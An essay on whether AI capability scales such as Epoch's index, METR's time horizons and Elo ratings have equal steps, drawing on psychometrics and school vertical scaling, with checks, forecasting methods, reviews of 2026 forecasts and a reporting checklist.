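METR's comparisons with skilled people show who is ahead on a task, but a claim that AI progress has sped up also needs a scale with equal steps. A good fit to the test results cannot establish that the steps are equal. Lord (1975) made this point about school and aptitude tests in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*. If one ability scale fits the answers, so does any rescaling that preserves its order, provided the curves relating ability to the chance of success change to match.

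### Why the answers cannot fix the scale

Let Pⱼ(θ) be the chance that a system of ability θ gets item j right, and let h be an order-preserving rescaling, so that the system's new ability is h(θ). Give each item a new success curve, P*ⱼ(x) = Pⱼ(h⁻¹(x)). The predicted chance of success on the new scale is then

P*ⱼ(h(θ)) = Pⱼ(h⁻¹(h(θ))) = Pⱼ(θ)

Every prediction is the same as before, so no number of answers can favour one scale over the other.

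Lord had a practical reason to try another scale. In all six sets of test data described in an earlier version of the paper, Lord (1974), harder items tended to have steeper success curves, and a suitable rescaling of ability removed the pattern. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives one of these rescalings as proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

The steps from an ability of −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2 are equal on the old scale, but on the new scale the second is almost three times as large as the first. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale.

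Similarly, the newer and harder benchmarks in Epoch's index tend to have steeper slopes. A rescaling like Lord's would stretch the top of the index and make the 2024 speedup look larger, but Lewis's correction for underestimated slopes, described earlier, would make it look smaller.

### When a scale does have a unit

Many scales fit the answers equally well, but equal gains do not have equal effects on all of them. In the Rasch model, one extra unit of ability adds one log-odds unit on every item, regardless of the item's difficulty or the system's starting ability. If we replace ability θ with strength, e^θ, the predictions stay the same, but the effect of a step depends on where it starts. Going from a strength of 1 to 2 adds 0.69 log-odds units, while going from 10 to 11 adds only 0.10. So if a set of items follows the Rasch model, equal gains have equal effects on the log-odds only on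 the ability scale, though its zero and unit size can be chosen freely.

This reply still takes for granted that log-odds are the right way to express a chance of success. The theory of additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, avoids that assumption. It uses only the order of the chances, including which of them are equal. In this invented example, three systems attempt three items:

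| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| System B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| System C | 88% | 73% | 50% |

System A does as well on item 1 as B does on item 2, so the improvement from A to B exactly makes up for the extra difficulty of item 2. The improvement from B to C makes up for the same extra difficulty, since B has a 73% chance on item 1 and C has a 73% chance on item 2. The gap between A and B therefore equals the gap between B and C. Comparing items 2 and 3 gives the same result. Squaring all the percentages would not affect the argument, because equal percentages would stay equal.

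#### How to test the condition

Ballou explains that such comparisons produce an interval scale only if the items have the same order of difficulty for every system and every pair of items used as a ruler gives consistent results.

Epoch's benchmarks don't meet the first requirement, because ARC-AGI should be harder than WeirdML for weaker models but easier for stronger ones. The index could still be an interval scale, because a more general version of the theory, published in 1971, allows each item to have its own slope, as Epoch's formula does. But that would require the benchmarks to satisfy the more general version's conditions and the assumed curve to be correct.

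The simplest test of the Rasch condition is to check whether the gap between two systems, in log-odds, is the same on easy and hard items. Zheng and colleagues' results on programming problems fail this test badly. From o3-mini to o4-mini-high, the gain was about 1.7 log-odds units on medium problems but less than 0.4 on easy ones. Each group mixes problems of different difficulty, which distorts these figures somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a fourfold difference. The ranking of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro even reversed between easy and medium problems.

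For ratings, the equivalent test is whether odds multiply along a chain of players, as the Elo model assumes. If A has 3 to 1 odds against B, and B has 3 to 1 odds against C, then A should have 9 to 1 odds against C. A federation can check this directly if it has enough games between players with very different ratings.

Such tests are hard to run on people. Ballou notes that each person answers few questions and the result is usually either right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate the chances of success before they can compare them. Many violations would go unnoticed. AI systems are easier to test because a researcher can reset a model and give it the same item hundreds of times.

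A good fit can also come from selection. Publishers who use the Rasch model discard items whose curves cross, so the remaining items fit partly because the others were removed. An AI benchmark built this way would need a further test on tasks not selected for their fit.

#### Michell's challenge

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities without testing whether they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* recounts one of his arguments. Suppose every test item separated systems perfectly, so that all those above a certain ability passed and all those below it failed. The results would show that a system that passed ten items was better than one that passed nine, but not by how much. It seems odd that making measurement perfect would eliminate the interval scale.

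Lewis replies that an item with a sharp threshold may not be better, because it shows only pass or fail, whereas a chance of success can take many values. But this defence works only if the chance reflects ability and not noise in the test. The evidence for AI is mixed. On about two thirds of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. For those tasks, the smooth curve describes differences between tasks more than the model's unreliability on any one of them.

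#### Two valid units for one skill

A scale can also pass every formal test and still measure something other than what its users want. In Ballou's example, a firm rotates workers among machines and records the output of each pair. Each pair's output equals the share of time the worker pays attention multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. Suppose three workers pay attention 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. An expert in conjoint measurement would report equal gaps between them, because each worker produces twice as much as the one before on any machine. An engineer who timed their attention with a stopwatch would report that the second gap is twice the first. Both have at least an interval scale, and the firm must decide which one suits its purpose.

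Equal gains in Rasch units may not seem like equal amounts of learning. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of ability on any question, whether it requires adding small numbers or factoring polynomials. Ballou showed 108 members of an education department two sets of seven maths questions, one at about the level of a second grader (aged 7 or 8) and one at about the level of a ninth grader (aged 14 or 15). He asked which of two students, one given each set, would have to learn more maths to go from two right answers to seven. Only 15 people said the amounts were equal, as the Rasch model implies. Another 47 chose the student with the harder set, 13 chose the student with the easier set, and 33 said there was no way to tell.

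The poll was informal, and some respondents were thinking of the time a student would need. It still shows that most of them were not measuring knowledge in units of success on test items. Lewis makes the same point about AI. Even a capability index that satisfied the Rasch model would have equal steps only in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

### What school testing learned

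Publishers of school tests have worked on this problem for decades. To follow children over several years, they give harder tests to each successive grade and repeat some items in the tests for neighbouring grades. The shared items let them join the tests into one long scale, called a vertical scale. Epoch builds its index in much the same way, though Lewis points out that it has far less data, with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

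Linking tests into a single scale works when the method's assumptions are true. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated students in four grades whose answers followed the Rasch model and whose average ability rose by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units from one grade to the next. Linking the tests one after another gave estimated gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40.

We can't compare real children's scores with their true growth, because we don't know their true growth. The average reading score on one widely used American test in 1981 rose 91 points between first and second grade, 30 between third and fourth, and 5 between eleventh and twelfth. In maths, the yearly gain fell from 186 points to zero. Errors in joining the tests could have caused these declines, so Ballou also examined a 2005 test that drew all its questions from a single bank. Reading gains still fell, from 14.7 points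 between second and third grade to 1.9 between eighth and ninth. Either children learn much less each year as they get older, or a point represents more learning at the top of the scale.

#### One year of school, many sizes

The size of a year's growth also varies greatly between tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared the scales of 16 American states. Measured in standard deviations, average growth in reading fell from 0.55 between third and fourth grade to 0.29 between seventh and eighth. In maths it fell from 0.53 to 0.33. But growth in reading between third and fourth grade ranged from 0.33 in one state to 1.29 in another, and children in one state are unlikely to have learned four times as much as children in another. The choice between the Rasch model and a more flexible one explained almost none of the variation,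 and the states had not documented many of their other choices.

Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) isolated one of those choices in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*. They applied the Rasch model to one set of maths results from grades 3 to 7 and changed only which shared items linked the tests. Growth looked much larger when the shared items came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade items also seemed less comparable across grades. An AI index might likewise show different growth depending on whether easy or hard benchmarks connect older models to newer ones. An analyst can check this by leaving out each kind in turn.

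#### Gaps between groups

Unequal steps matter even more when one group's growth is compared with another's. Ballou used maths results for 98,760 students to look for a scale on which the median student gains the same amount every year, and found that a slightly curved rescaling was enough. On the original scale, a student at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as much as one at the 10th for both to keep their ranks between second and third grade, compared with 7.9 times as much on the new scale.

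Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled the reading scores of Black and white American children without changing the order of the scores. They searched for the rescalings that made the gap between the two groups grow the least and the most during the first four years of school. The table gives the gap in standard deviations in two national surveys.

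| Survey | Scale | Start of school | Third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY | Original | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CNLSY | Smallest growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CNLSY | Largest growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| ECLS-K | Original | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | Smallest growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | Largest growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The same answers can therefore produce a gap that nearly disappears or one that grows from near zero to large, depending on the scale. Some of these scales are implausible. In the first survey, the extreme ones have long stretches where scores hardly differ, separated by sudden jumps. Bond and Lang therefore also applied a reasonable rule, choosing scales by how well early scores predicted later ones. On those scales, the gap in the first survey shrank by about 0.05 instead of growing by 0.36, and the gap in the second grew by 0.26 instead of 0.35.

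### Checks for an AI scale

Nobody can prove from test results alone that a scale's steps are equal, but an analyst can find out how much a particular conclusion depends on that assumption.

#### Refit with another curve

The first check is to fit the same data with a different link function. Ho and colleagues did this for the capability index by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the benchmark scores almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data give no reason to prefer the logistic curve.

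The size of a step can still differ a lot between the two fits. When scores rise from 50% to 88.1% and then to 98.2%, as in the earlier example, the two steps are equal on the logistic curve, but on a straight line the second is only about a quarter of the first. An analyst should therefore compare the conclusions of the two fits as well as how closely they match the data. METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon, for example, depends heavily on the analysis, but its estimate of the doubling time hardly does.

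Bond and Lang's search suggests a tougher version of this check, calculating how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The capability index rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, so progress would have been steady if each later point represented 51% as much capability as an earlier one. Lewis's correction for steeper benchmarks would reduce a later point to about 75% of an earlier one. On that evidence, unequal steps could explain only some of the acceleration.

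#### Compare steps with an independent measure

A strong chess engine can judge every move, which provides a measure of play that is independent of ratings. In *CSE702 Week 3*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, uses games from 2010 to 2019 to test whether several measures of move quality rise in a straight line with players' ratings. The table shows how closely a straight line fits each measure (R²), first with the official ratings and then with an adjustment proposed by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas. The adjustment squeezes ratings of 1,000 to 2,000 into the range from 1,400 to 2,000.

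| Measure of move quality | Official ratings | Adjusted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per move, scaled | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Share of moves that match the engine's first choice | Curved | 0.991 |
| Number of errors worth a quarter of a pawn or more | Curved | 0.993 |

Across the range, average error falls by about the same amount with each Elo point in the official ratings, while the number of clear mistakes falls more evenly with the adjusted ratings. The data cannot show which version has equal steps, because each measure of quality has its own scale. The doubt is greatest below 2,000, where the adjustment turns 100 points into 60, while ratings above that level stay the same.

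Regan had reason to distrust the low ratings even without a curve, because new players enter and leave the bottom of the pool quickly and FIDE had lowered the minimum rating. The evidence that Elo steps are equal is therefore fairly good among strong players, but the distance from a beginner to a strong club player could be overstated by two thirds.

An analyst can run the same check on AI by comparing index points with something the index doesn't use, such as how often professionals accept a model's work without changes. If several such measures rise linearly with the index, it is more plausible that the index's steps are equal. Scientists came to trust thermometers in a similar way. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same proportion, but thermometers using them agree closely enough to suggest that they measure the same quantity, and physicists later found a theory that explained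 the differences. Lewis doubts that AI measures agree that well, because some rise linearly and others exponentially.

#### Compare steps with compute or training time

Ballou discusses another way to compare gains, which is by the effort needed to produce them. Two five-point gains would count as equal if they required the same amount of teaching. Schools cannot use this method because nobody can measure inputs such as the clarity of a teacher's explanations, but AI developers can at least count computing operations.

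A tester can repeatedly double a system's computing power and record how many points it gains each time. If each doubling adds about the same number of points, from weak play to strong, then equal steps on the scale correspond to equal multiples of compute. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, according to Grace, so Elo fits this pattern only roughly. Testers can also use training compute, or the hours of practice people need to move up the scale.

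Shrinking gains are hard to interpret. If doubling compute adds 60 points at first and 30 later, each later point may represent a larger improvement in skill, or extra compute may have become less useful. In engine chess, draws are a third possible explanation. The check therefore measures how much compute progress takes, and it shows that steps are equal only if the size of a step is defined by the compute it takes.

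Some researchers express progress in compute. A model's effective compute is the number of operations needed to match the performance of an earlier reference model. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the operations, "ten times more efficient" is a meaningful ratio. Lewis warns that this doesn't imply the new model is ten times as capable when it uses as many operations as the old one.

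#### Repeat the conclusion on other scales

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) designed their study, *Frontier Lag*, with this check in mind. They compared the language models tested in research papers with the best model publicly available at the time. Their main scale was Epoch's index, and they named two others for checking the results, LMArena's ratings and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The three are partly independent, because LMArena's ratings come from votes instead of benchmark scores.

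The median paper tested models 10.45 index points below the best available, and the gap widened by 4.07 points a year. Most papers would still be testing weaker models under any rescaling of the index that preserves the order of scores. But the gap may not be widening if recent points represent less capability than earlier ones, so the widening is the result to repeat on the other scales. Gringras and Salahshoor also track how much older the tested models are than the best ones, and measuring that lag in months requires no unit of capability.

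Other choices can matter more than the scale. In the 746 papers that stated their testing dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points. For most of the rest, the dates had to be estimated.

### Units from outside the test

The checks above start from an existing scale. A more ambitious approach defines difficulty independently of how today's models or people perform.

#### Difficulty in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures an item's difficulty by how much searching it would take to find the answer. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which follows the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item must have one clearly simplest rule. The sequence a, b, b, c, c doesn't qualify because two equally simple rules continue it with different letters.

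The difficulty of an item is the smallest value, over all instructions p that produce the right continuation, of

−log₂(probability of p) + log₂(number of tokens needed to run p)

A fixed language model supplies the probability, given the visible part of the sequence. If the best instruction has a probability of one in a million and takes 1,000 tokens to run, the item's difficulty is about 30 bits, with 20 from the probability and 10 from the run length. A systematic search would need roughly a billion steps, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps. The scale has a true zero and a fixed unit, and it can measure the difficulty of items that no person or AI can solve yet.

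Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of items to twelve models. Success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's index. These results support the order of the items and models but are not evidence that the scale's steps are equal, because any rescaling that preserves order leaves a rank correlation unchanged.

The unit also depends on the language model that supplies the probabilities, and the true difficulty may be lower than measured if there is a simpler instruction that nobody has found. Most importantly, bits measure the amount of search. Going from 50 bits to 60 multiplies the search by 1,024, and so does going from 100 to 110. Whether those are equal gains in skill is still an open question, the same one the engineer and the measurement expert disagreed about.

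#### The share of people who can do it

We could also measure a task's difficulty by the share of people who can do it. On a scale that adds one unit each time the share falls tenfold, a task that one person in ten can do has a difficulty of 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do has a difficulty of 3. The unit is easy to explain and doesn't depend on AI models.

A scale that rates a task's difficulty by how few people can do it depends on who is counted and what they have practised. For example, few people can read Sanskrit, mainly because few have tried to learn. Like a count of the people still ahead of the AI, the scale also makes steady progress appear to accelerate near the top of the human range. It can't measure progress beyond that range, because a task that nobody can do has no finite difficulty.

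#### Later outcomes

A third kind of unit is based on a later outcome. Bond and Lang, in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. The Black-white gap seemed to grow quickly in the early school years, but after they corrected for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant.

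For AI, the outcome could be how much customers will pay for a model's work. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because people already care about them. But each outcome gives a different scale. A model that earns twice the revenue may not save twice the time, and a small improvement can earn a lot if it wins the whole market.

### How the scales compare

The grades below apply to each scale's use as a measure of skill. A scale gets "order only" if nothing supports treating its steps as equal, and "equal steps, within limits" if its steps have a defined meaning and some independent support.

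| Scale | What a step means | Result of the checks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | One more item right | Step size depends on the mix of items | Order only |
| Percentile | One more per cent of a group overtaken | Steps shrink where people are crowded and grow at the top | Order only |
| Log-odds on one test | A fixed multiple of the odds of success | Sound if gains match on easy and hard items, which they often do not | Equal steps, if the items pass |
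| Elo rating | A fixed multiple of the odds of winning | Good support from move quality above 2,000, weaker below; rough match with compute; distorted by draws | Equal steps, within limits |
| Capability index | A gain set by the assumed curve | Overall trend survives other curves; single steps may not | Trends, but not exact ratios |
| Time horizon in minutes | One more minute of human work | Meaningful for labour, but not as a measure of skill | Order only |
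| Time horizon on a logarithmic axis | A fixed multiple of human working time | Doubling time is stable; steps between 2 and 30 minutes are too easy | Equal steps, within limits |
| Difficulty in bits | A doubling of the search | Order agrees with other measures; nobody has shown that the steps do | Promising but unproven |

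## Dating a past or future crossing

A scale only has to rank results correctly to date a past crossing, so a scale marked "order only" in the table above is enough. Forecasting a crossing is harder, because extending a trend assumes that the scale's later steps are comparable to its earlier ones.

### A past crossing

1. Fix the human landmarks on the same test and under the same rules as the AI results. If a landmark moves, give its date. The top Codeforces rating, for example, was 4,009 in November 2024 and 3,792 in May 2026.
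2. For each landmark, find the last date when the best AI system was still below it and the first date when a system was at or above it.
3. Subtract the dates. If AI passed the lower landmark between a₁ and a₂ and the upper one between b₁ and b₂, the crossing took at least b₁ − a₂ years and at most b₂ − a₁.
4. Use a scale only to estimate a date inside these bounds, and report the bounds with it.

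The second step requires the best system available at the time from any company. Judging by OpenAI's models alone, AI passed the median Codeforces contestant in September 2024, but AlphaCode 2 was already at the 85th percentile in December 2023. Wide error bars can also leave it unclear whether a result is above or below a landmark. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so that result doesn't establish whether AI had passed a 24-hour time horizon.

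The fourth step usually matters little. In the invented example near the start, switching between raw and squared scores moved the estimated date by only about three months.

### Go with two lower landmarks

For Go, AI Impacts reports more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman play. The start is uncertain because early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. Informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so AI can't have reached beginner level before then. Counting to 2017, the crossing took between 30 and 49 years.

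The beginner in this calculation barely plays and is ranked 30 kyu. There are 30 steps from there to 1 dan and another six to 7 dan, the top amateur rank. The professional ranks are closer together and might add the equivalent of a few more steps, for a total of about 40.

If the human range starts instead at 1 dan, taken as the level of a weak performer among people who have trained seriously for years, it contains only about a quarter of the steps. At an even pace, programs would have needed about 8 to 12 years to climb that quarter, not 30 to 49. A proper estimate would use the date when a program first held a rank of 1 dan instead of assuming an even pace.

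Both landmarks are legitimate, and the choice depends on the question. The beginner is the right starting point for measuring how much warning people get between the first passable AI and the best. If the question is how long AI takes to get from an ordinary professional to an exceptional one, the count should start from people with training, since few employers hire beginners.

### A future crossing

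To forecast a crossing, a forecaster should extend the trend on at least two defensible scales and report the range of dates. If one scale deserves more weight, it is the one where trends fitted only to earlier results best predicted later ones.

The system from the S-curve table, which gains one log-odds unit a year, shows how far a forecast can go wrong on an unsuitable scale. Suppose the champion scores 95%, or 2.94 log-odds units, and a forecaster draws a straight line through the system's latest raw score and the one from a year earlier.

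| Score now | Points gained in the last year | Forecast wait | True wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 15 | 4.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 23 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 73% | 23 | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 88% | 15 | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |

At 27%, the system has gained 15 points in the past year and needs 68 more, so a straight line gives a wait of 4.5 years. That is too long because the curve is about to steepen. From 50% on, the forecast waits are too short because the curve is about to flatten. The expected crossing date moves about 1.6 years earlier between the first forecast and the second, and the forecaster might well announce that AI progress had sped up, even though it had not.

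A straight line in log-odds would give the right date every time, but only because the example assumes steady progress in log-odds. If the system instead gained ten raw points a year and had just gone from 50% to 60%, it would reach 95% in 3.5 years, while the log-odds line would predict 6.3. Without evidence for either scale, the forecast is a range of about three and a half to six years.

#### Choosing between scales

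To compare two scales, a forecaster can hide the most recent results, fit a trend to the earlier ones on each scale, and see which trend more accurately predicts the dates of the hidden results. The errors should be measured in months, because index points can't be compared with percentage points.

A curve that fits past results closely can still forecast badly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives an example from the training of a small language model, OLMo-3-7B. An S-curve fit the model's accuracy on the WinoGrande benchmark well over the first 80,000 training steps, but overshot its accuracy at 1.4 million steps by about 11 percentage points. On a set of competition maths problems, a power law for a substitute measure predicted the held-out value almost exactly. Because the two tests differ, and the substitute measure still has to be converted into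 a score, this is better evidence for checking forecasts than for using that measure.

Results can also be held out by task family. In their study of METR's time-horizon scale, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. A curved conversion from human working time to difficulty did better than a straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. This tests the scale on unseen tasks but not on later models. It also provides little evidence about tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the conversion could turn flat or steep again.

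According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), agreement between several independent trends should raise confidence in a forecast, and disagreement is a warning. The Epoch index and METR's time horizons are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on maths and programming, so they can agree and both be wrong.

An error in the level of a scale often affects the estimated date of a crossing less than an error in the measured rate of progress. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in task lengths could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

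### Forecasts and outcomes

#### The Epoch index to October 2028

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability index linearly, at 0.55 units a year, to about 4.4 in October 2028. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). These seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their formula converts 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours, which would be 48 working weeks.

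The interval is wide mostly because of the conversion from index units to weeks. The estimated pace ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the low and high estimates differ by 0.66 units after three years. That gap is little more than a year's progress on the index, but it becomes a factor of 11 in weeks.

Extending the horizon itself in a straight line gives a very different answer. The formula gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 181 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. A line through those two points reaches only about 7 hours by October 2028, but METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, more than two and a half years earlier.

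The index forecast has been much more accurate so far. For November 2026 it implies a horizon of 28 to 40 hours, depending on whether the line is drawn forward from GPT-5's value or back from 4.4. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours that month, although they used a new set of tasks.

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. A line fitted to the results available in September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's models. They deliberately chose the worst possible moment for a forecast, just as reasoning models arrived, and every model that set a new record afterwards was a reasoning model. The error therefore came mainly from a change in the pace of progress, though newer benchmarks with steeper slopes may have exaggerated that change.

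#### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon of any model by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and expected a horizon of over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

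The January forecast extrapolated the logarithm of the horizon, starting from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The notes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* show how much the result depended on the past period used to estimate the growth rate.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (about 7 months) | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 16 hours |
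| 6 months | Rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| 118 days | Trend since 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 alone | 54 hours |

All four rows use the same scale, so the range from 16 to 54 hours comes entirely from different assumptions about pace. A straight line in hours from GPT-5 through Opus 4.5 would have given about 14.5 hours, which is lower than all four rows.

The March revision followed METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Three more doublings at the 2025 pace would bring that to roughly 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them on all six attempts. Human times had been measured for only five of those 19 tasks and were estimated for the rest.

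November's figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the revised forecast. The pace had not slowed, since horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. But at that pace, a horizon of 27 hours in November implies that February's best model had a horizon of only about 5 hours on the new tasks, not the 12 METR had estimated. Either METR's earlier estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. The revised forecast therefore seems to have been wrong mainly because Cotra took its starting point from a scale that was near its ceiling. This conclusion is provisional, because Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like METR's earlier ones and no longer expected METR to be able to measure those results.

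Cotra also doubted that hours of human work remain a good unit for very long tasks. Counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could do it in a minute if each took a page or so. Large software projects can also be split up, though an hour of debugging mostly can't. If a month-long project is really a set of shorter tasks, the time horizon of an AI that can do each of them and keep track of the whole could jump from days to months with little gain in skill. METR's Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

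#### A plateau that did not come

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data on 15 leading models to argue that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the models' time horizons in minutes and found that it had already passed its steepest point in June 2025.

Such a curve levels off at twice the height it has at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve could hardly rise above five hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to 12.

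Much of this error comes from the choice of scale. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, where a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as one on a two-minute horizon. A few recent models therefore determined the shape of the curve, and their progress in minutes happened to look like a straight line. The S-curve's squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.

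Their second model multiplied one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. At least up to November, this model got the pace wrong. It predicted that reasoning gains would start to run out in June, but horizons kept doubling. Ge and colleagues said they wanted only to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast. Those forecasts are fragile, since data from before a plateau often can't rule one out, but their S-curve forecast was at least as fragile.

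#### From tests to work

A forecast that is accurate for a test can still be wrong about the work people want to know about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. But Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October, so adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct it. A better scale or a better estimate of the pace would not fix the problem either, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

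#### Will the pace hold?

Even on a perfect scale, a straight line misdates a crossing if the pace of progress changes. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed to estimate how much AI is helping the company's researchers. Progress also depends on computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to explain the doubling. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, which suggests a speedup in labour of four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

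If the feedback loop mentioned earlier takes hold, the pace could keep rising. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and METR's evidence that AI is the main cause is redacted. A forecaster can therefore give dates for at least two paces. In the worked example, the system at 50% would reach the champion's level in 2.9 years at its current pace and in 1.5 years at double that pace.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

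AI Impacts has measured sudden technological advances by how many years of earlier progress they represent. The method divides the size of the jump by the previous yearly gain:

years of progress = (new result − result expected from the trend) / previous gain per year

The answer depends on the scale even though the units cancel, because a nonlinear rescaling can stretch the jump and the earlier progress by different amounts.

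Claude Opus 4.6 is a good illustration. METR put it at 719 minutes, against 293 for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the longest horizon grew by about 43 minutes a year on average. The step of 426 minutes is therefore equal to almost ten years of earlier progress. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, and at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months that is nine months of progress. (Subtracting the two and a half months of progress that the trend would have brought anyway barely changes the first figure and reduces the second to between six and seven months.)

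Converting a score gap into years also depends on which period's pace is used as the baseline. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on the index of Ho and colleagues, which is 1.6 years of progress at the pace before April 2024 and 0.8 years at the pace after it.

A jump is easier to compare across scales if we describe it by the landmarks it passes, for example from below the median contestant to above the champion.

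### A reporting checklist

For a past crossing, report:

1. the test, its rules, and the people who define each landmark, including how much training they had;
2. the last system below each landmark and the first at or above it, with dates;
3. the shortest and longest crossing times that fit those dates;
4. the scale behind any single date given inside the bounds.

For a future crossing, add:

5. the scales extended, the past period that supplied the pace, and the date each scale gives;
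6. how well the same method would have predicted results it had not seen, in months of error;
7. whether the latest results are near a floor or a ceiling;
8. the date if the pace halves or doubles;
9. the result that would show the forecast to be wrong, and when to check it.
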